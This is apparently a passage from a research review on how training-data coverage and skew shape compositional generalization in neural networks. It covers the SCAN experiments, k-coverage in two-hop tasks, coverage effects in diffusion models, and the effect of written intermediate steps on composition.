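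Larger models can be less affected by how often a task appears in the training data. *Why Larger Models Learn More* (2026) reports that models learned common tasks first, but larger models learned rare tasks much better than smaller ones. *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (2025) found that models sometimes followed cues such as popularity even when the numbers they had stored supported the other answer. Larger models chose more sensibly between the cues and the numbers.

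None of these studies changed the skew of the training data and then examined the circuits for arithmetic, grammar or comparison. Chan and colleagues changed the skew but inferred strategies from the models' answers. Nikankin and colleagues and Kantamneni and Tegmark examined circuits but didn't vary the training data. Researchers have done both for induction heads, which copy from context, but that work doesn't show whether skew leads a network to build a rule or a collection of heuristics.

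The closest evidence on whether skew affects which circuits form is a correlation. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that the more often a model had seen the two halves of a fact together, the better a simple linear formula tended to capture how it got from one to the other. A model could still be accurate when the formula worked poorly. One model named the constellations of stars with 84% accuracy, although the formula worked for only 44% of them and each pair had appeared together only about 21 times. Two models with the same accuracy could therefore have different circuits. Researchers could test the effect of skew directly by training otherwise identical models on uniform and Zipfian versions of the same sums and comparing their neurons.

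## Which combinations a learner must see to generalize systematically

A learner can know every part of a task and still fail when the parts appear in a new combination. Researchers call success on such combinations systematic generalization. It depends partly on which combinations the learner has already seen, and two training sets can contain different combinations even when each part appears as often in one set as in the other.

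### Familiar parts, new combinations

Suppose a learner has to follow commands that pair one of four verbs with one of four modifiers. Training sets A and B each contain eight of the 16 possible commands, all equally often. The table shows which sets contain each command.

| | twice | thrice | left | right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| walk | A, B | A, B | – | – |
| run | A | A, B | B | – |
| look | – | – | A, B | A, B |
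| jump | B | – | A | A, B |

Every word appears in two commands in each set, so the sets have the same skew, type count and token frequencies, and both cover half of the combinations. Neither set contains "look twice", although both contain *look* and *twice* in other commands.

In set A, *walk* and *run* appear only with a number of times, and *look* and *jump* only with a direction. A learner might reasonably conclude that these are two kinds of verb and that "look twice" is not a proper command. Set B doesn't divide the verbs this way. *Look* and *run* both appear with *left*, *run* and *walk* both appear with *thrice*, and *walk* also appears with *twice*. A learner that swaps words it has seen in the same position can therefore arrive at "look twice" from set B but not from set A. A learner with the rule that *twice* means doing any action two times could handle "look twice" with either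 set.

### The SCAN experiments

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether recurrent networks trained from scratch could turn commands like these into actions. Their data set, SCAN, has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command has one correct sequence of actions. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turning left twice, jumping once and walking three times.

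With a random 80% of the SCAN commands in training, the best network got 99.8% of the others right. Even 4% was enough for about 93%. But most SCAN commands join two shorter ones with "and" or "after". Even a 2% training sample contained every shorter command in the test, about eight times each on average, so the network mostly had to combine commands it had already seen.

The researchers then trained the networks on "jump" only by itself and on every other verb in all its combinations. The best network got 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. In the same test with "turn left", the score was 90.3%. Each of these commands made up about 10% of training, so frequency can't explain the difference. Lake and Baroni point out that the action of turning left is also part of commands such as "walk left", so the networks had seen how it fits into longer sequences, while the action of jumping appeared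 only in "jump".

A learner with the right rules would not have needed to see "jump" in any combinations, but the network did much better after seeing a few. The researchers kept "jump" and its combinations at 10% of training and varied the number of different combinations. The network got 38.3% of the remaining "jump" commands right with 8 combinations, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32.

A network could also be highly accurate without having learned the rules. In a typical run of the "turn left" test, all 45 errors were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could follow "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left".

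A small translation experiment gave a similar result. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its French translation, a network correctly translated only one of eight new sentences with "daxy". It translated all eight correctly with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalization. Lake and Baroni themselves acknowledge that a network that sees "jump" only on its own may lack evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. The "jump" training set has the same problem as set A, in a more extreme form.

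### Changing the network or the training

In *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018), Loula and colleagues tested networks on new combinations, such as "jump around right", of words that had already appeared in other combinations. They report considerable generalization but, according to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. The 2019 paper also reports that convolutional networks did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors, so they had not fully mastered any of the rules.

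Some researchers changed the network instead. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) describes a design that did substantially better on SCAN than other recurrent networks. The paper attributes the earlier failures to real biases in the training data. For the "jump" test, for instance, the training data never included "jump" with a modifier.

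*Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (Lake and Baroni, 2023) kept a standard architecture but trained the network on a changing stream of compositional tasks, so it practiced composing in general and not just with one set of commands. The study compared seven models with people. Symbolic models were perfectly systematic but too rigid, while ordinary neural networks were flexible but unsystematic. Only the network trained on the stream of tasks was both systematic and flexible enough to resemble people. It also did better on several existing tests of systematic generalization. So the failures on SCAN were not a fixed limit of neural networks, and perfect rule-following is not quite the right standard for a model of people.

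### When two fragments are interchangeable

Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, worked out how far a learner can get by swapping parts that behave alike. An earlier version of the paper called this the coverage principle. Their main example is a two-hop task, in which a first step produces an intermediate value and a second step uses it:

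$$t = f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2),\, x_3)$$

The question "What is the capital of the country where Alice was born?" has this form. The first step uses Alice and "country of birth" to find France, and the second uses France and "capital" to find Paris. Suppose a learner knows no geography and sees only the questions and answers in this table. Training never mentions France, although France is the correct answer to the first step in all three rows.

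| | Capital | Currency | National day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's country of birth | Paris | euro | not shown |
| Bob's country of residence | Paris | not shown | not shown |
| Carol's country of birth | not shown | not shown | 14 July |

The learner can treat "Alice's country" and "Bob's country" as interchangeable because they have the same capital, so it can infer that Bob's country uses the euro. It can't infer anything about Carol's country, because no question in training links it to the others. One more example, that the capital of Carol's country is Paris, would let the learner infer three other answers: the currency of Carol's country and the national days of Alice's and Bob's countries.

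Chang and colleagues call two fragments of input functionally *k*-equivalent if they share at least *k* contexts in the training data and give the same answer in every one. The ***k*-coverage** of a training set is the set of all inputs that a learner can reach from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments any number of times. Ordinary coverage is the share of combinations that appear in the training data, whereas *k*-coverage also includes combinations that the learner can work out from them.

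A learner that relies only on these swaps can't determine the answers to questions the swaps don't reach, because the training data would be equally consistent with other answers. To test this, the researchers trained transformers from scratch on a two-hop task with 50 tokens and randomly chosen functions, which left no other pattern to learn. On inputs outside the *k*-coverage, accuracy stayed at about 2%, the level of guessing, however long training lasted.

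A single shared context was not enough in practice. With 5,000 training examples, a learner that generalized from one shared context could have answered every test question that used only familiar steps. The networks needed about 20,000 examples, roughly a third of the possible combinations of familiar steps, to answer all of these questions correctly. With 10,000 examples, they learned fastest on the questions supported by the most shared contexts.

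Probability may partly explain this. In a random task with 50 tokens, two fragments have a 1 in 50 chance of leading to the same intermediate value. If they lead to different values, they have a 1 in 50 chance of giving the same answer in any one context, just as two countries can share a currency. So when two fragments agree in one shared context, they are only about 50% likely to be interchangeable. When they agree in two, the probability rises to about 98%.

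### Why the required data grow at least quadratically

With $n$ tokens, there are $n^2$ possible fragments $(x_1, x_2)$. A learner can't link a fragment it has never seen to others, so it needs at least about $n^2$ examples.

It needs more if it requires several shared contexts. With $N$ training examples, each fragment appears with about $m = N/n^2$ of the $n$ possible third tokens, so two fragments share about $m^2/n$ of them. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least $k$ is roughly $(m^2/n)^k$. Each fragment has about $n$ others with the same intermediate value, and it has to link to at least one of them, so $n(m^2/n)^k$ has to be at least about 1. Solving for $N$ gives

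$$N \gtrsim n^{\,2.5 - 0.5/k}$$

This rough count gives the same exponent that Chang and colleagues proved, ignoring logarithmic factors. The table compares the theory with their measurements and shows how much more data a learner needs when the number of tokens doubles.

| Task | Exponent | Data needed when tokens double |
|---|---|---|
| Two hops, theory, $k = 1$ | 2 | 4 times |
| Two hops, theory, $k = 2$ | 2.25 | 4.8 times |
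| Two hops, theory, very large $k$ | 2.5 | 5.7 times |
| Two hops, measured | 2.26 | 4.8 times |
| Three hops, measured | 2.58 | 6.0 times |

The number of possible two-hop inputs grows eightfold when the number of tokens doubles, so the share of combinations a learner has to see gets smaller. The exponents stayed about the same as the networks grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion weights.

In some tasks, a learner has very few fragments to swap. If $x_2$ also affects the second step directly, two fragments are interchangeable only when they share both $x_2$ and the intermediate value. With 50 tokens, each fragment then has about one possible partner, compared with about 50 in the ordinary two-hop task. The networks failed to generalize fully even when trained on about 50,000 of the 61,000 possible combinations. After 36,000 passes through the data, one reached 96%, but it still represented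 the same intermediate value differently for each $x_2$.

Chang and colleagues list other ways to generalize beyond *k*-coverage. A learner might know that a function gives the same answer when its inputs swap places, as addition does, or that two steps use the same operation. SCAN also requires the learner to know what *twice* does to any action. Swapping fragments with identical results isn't enough, because "jump twice" and "run twice" never have the same answer.

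### Distinct combinations in image models

Coverage also matters for networks that generate images. In *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models, which produce images by removing noise step by step, on simple pictures of shapes. They left out some combinations of features, such as a certain colour with a certain shape, and then asked the models to generate the missing combinations.

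With the total number of images fixed, models trained on more combinations of colour and shape were more accurate on combinations left out of training, even though they saw fewer images of each training combination. Adding images of the same combinations did not consistently improve accuracy.

The researchers also varied the number of shapes and colours, using about 15,000 training images each time. Accuracy on missing combinations was about 40% when each shape appeared with an average of two colours, between 59% and 100% with four, and 100% with six or more. The same percentage of combinations therefore helped more when there were more colours. At 25% coverage, for instance, a shape appears with two colours out of 8 but with four out of 16. As in the two-hop task, the number of different contexts in which each part appears seems to predict generalization better than the percentage of combinations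 covered.

Accuracy on missing combinations rose with coverage for most other pairs of features too:

| Features combined | Feature measured | 25% coverage | 50% coverage | 75% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Shape and count | Count | 70% | 84% | 46% |

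In these experiments every combination had the same number of images, so higher coverage also meant more training data. The last row is an exception, perhaps partly because the models often drew touching objects, which the researchers' software counted as one.

Training on more combinations did not teach the models to handle new values of a feature. A model trained on 75% of the combinations of position and size put objects in the right place 3.7% of the time when the position was outside the training range. Its accuracy on size also fell from nearly 100% to 8.9%, although the sizes were familiar.

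### When some parts are rare

When some parts are much more common than others, many combinations can be missing from the data. *Evolving language compositionality in a frequency-structured meaning space* shows a possible effect of this in simulated languages that pass from one network to the next. Each meaning has 16 on-or-off features, and each new network learns from the previous network's signals for 320 meanings.

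When whole meanings had Zipfian frequencies (α = 1), the networks still developed a stable language in which parts of a signal expressed parts of a meaning. The most common meanings took longer to fit the language's grammar, much as common English verbs are often irregular. When individual features rather than whole meanings had skewed frequencies, each network failed to reproduce the previous network's language.

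In that version, the most common feature is on half the time and the rarest about 3% of the time. The two rarest features are on together only about once in 960 meanings, so most samples of 320 meanings contain no example of that combination. With uniform frequencies, a sample would contain about 80 examples. The paper's own explanation is that rare features are almost always off, so learners have little reason to encode them.

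Power-law sampling of skills helped other networks learn composed rules, even though it also made some parts rare. The amount of data may explain the difference, since the network that learned to combine permutations trained on about 51 million samples. Skew among the parts probably matters much less when training is long enough to include many of the rare combinations.

### Composing in one pass or in written steps

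The networks that learned two-hop tasks had to answer immediately. When Chang and colleagues trained networks to write out each intermediate value first, the exponent for three hops fell from 2.58 to 1.76, and the exponents for two, three and five hops became nearly identical. Writing the steps turns one hard task into several easy ones, because the network no longer has to discover the intermediate values itself. But an exponent below 2 can't hold as the set of tokens keeps growing, because each step is a random table with about $n^2$ entries and a network can't predict an entry it has never seen.

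Written steps can also let a learner connect facts that never appeared together in training. In *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?*, Yin and Wang (2025) trained small transformers on pieces of longer chains. One piece might show that B is always 1 more than A, and another that C is always 2 more than B, with unrelated letters mixed in. The models then had to write out a whole chain, such as A = 100, B = 101, C = 103.

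The networks almost never put the letters in the right order without a worked example in the input, although they calculated the values correctly when given the steps before them. One worked example with different numbers usually fixed this. The networks also did poorly when the training pieces were less than about 0.3 times as long as the test chain, and much better above that ratio. For example, pieces of three letters could be enough for a chain of ten.

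This is real composition, since training included no full chains or worked examples of that length. But the worked example showed the order of the letters, so the network didn't have to work out which fact to use next. Yin and Wang found that it used induction heads to copy the order and retrieved the value it needed from earlier in the input. In one comparison, a transformer with two layers and two attention heads per layer got every chain right, while one with a single layer and a single head got 2.2% right.

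### Practising the parts or the whole task

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether teaching a model each step separately is enough when written steps are available. Reinforcement learning rewarded pretrained language models for correct final answers. Some models practised single operations, such as inserting 4 at a given position in the list [1, 2, 3]. Others practised several operations in a row, each applied to the result of the one before.

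Training on single operations often made the models better at those operations but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both. The gap was largest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to combine. On those tasks, the scores of models trained on single operations soon fell to almost zero as the problems got longer. A small test with software tools, where some requests needed several function calls, showed the same pattern.

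Errors accumulate over a sequence, but He and colleagues also blame poor coverage, because the middle of a long task can present situations that single-step practice rarely includes. Suppose one kind of situation makes up 1% of the practice problems but 10% of the steps in real tasks. A model that always fails in that situation, and only there, would have a 1% error rate on the practice problems but would fail about 88% of 20-step tasks.

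The comparison slightly favours training on sequences. Both groups of models trained for the same number of steps, but each sequence includes several operations, so the models trained on sequences got more practice with the operations. The extra practice can't easily explain why models that were already almost perfect at single operations failed to combine them. Training on sequences helped only modestly with tasks that required new skills.

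### The same procedure in a different form

A model may also have to apply a familiar procedure to a problem that looks different. Lin, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?*, studied this with planning problems, such as finding how quickly several people could cook a meal when some steps can happen at once. Solving these problems means finding the longest chain of steps that have to follow one another. The researchers wrote each problem in ordinary language, as a graph and as computer code.

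Training on graphs or code alone did not reliably help with problems in ordinary language. One model trained on graphs added up the times of all the steps when given a problem in words, which works only if no steps can overlap.

A model with 1.5 billion weights solved more problems in ordinary language when it trained on graphs first and ordinary language second. It got 78.2% right, compared with 69.8% after the same amount of training on ordinary language alone and 43.1% with the order reversed. Starting with code did not help, apparently because the model learned the procedure from it too slowly.

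Lin and colleagues then tested whether success on a problem was better predicted by having learned many fairly similar problems ("frequency") or a few that were very similar in structure ("analogy"). Analogy was a slightly better predictor. For the model trained on graphs and then language, its correlation with success on problems in ordinary language was 0.265, against 0.245 for frequency. When a model trained on language solved graph problems, the correlations were 0.148 and 0.124. These differences are too small to settle the question, and even the strongest correlation accounts for only about 7% of the variation in success. Both measures are based on similarity to training problems, so neither can show whether the model had learned a general procedure.

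### Old failures and current systems

None of these failures shows a limit on current AI systems. The best network on the random SCAN test had two layers of 200 units and was trained on no text except SCAN commands. The two-hop tasks were designed to exclude most of what helps a language model generalize, such as facts that appear in many forms and operations that work the same way everywhere. He and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Redhardt and colleagues, which found that larger models and more data can lead to generalization on new combinations of tasks if training covers enough of them.

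Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. The conjecture is a famous problem about how hard it is to find even approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on it for years, said that the proof uses a completely new construction. A system that could only repeat familiar combinations could not have produced this proof.

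The proof is much weaker evidence about what a network can compose in one pass, because a proof is a long series of written steps, each of which can build on the ones before it. A system could be very good at writing proofs and still need many examples before it could combine two unfamiliar facts without writing anything down.
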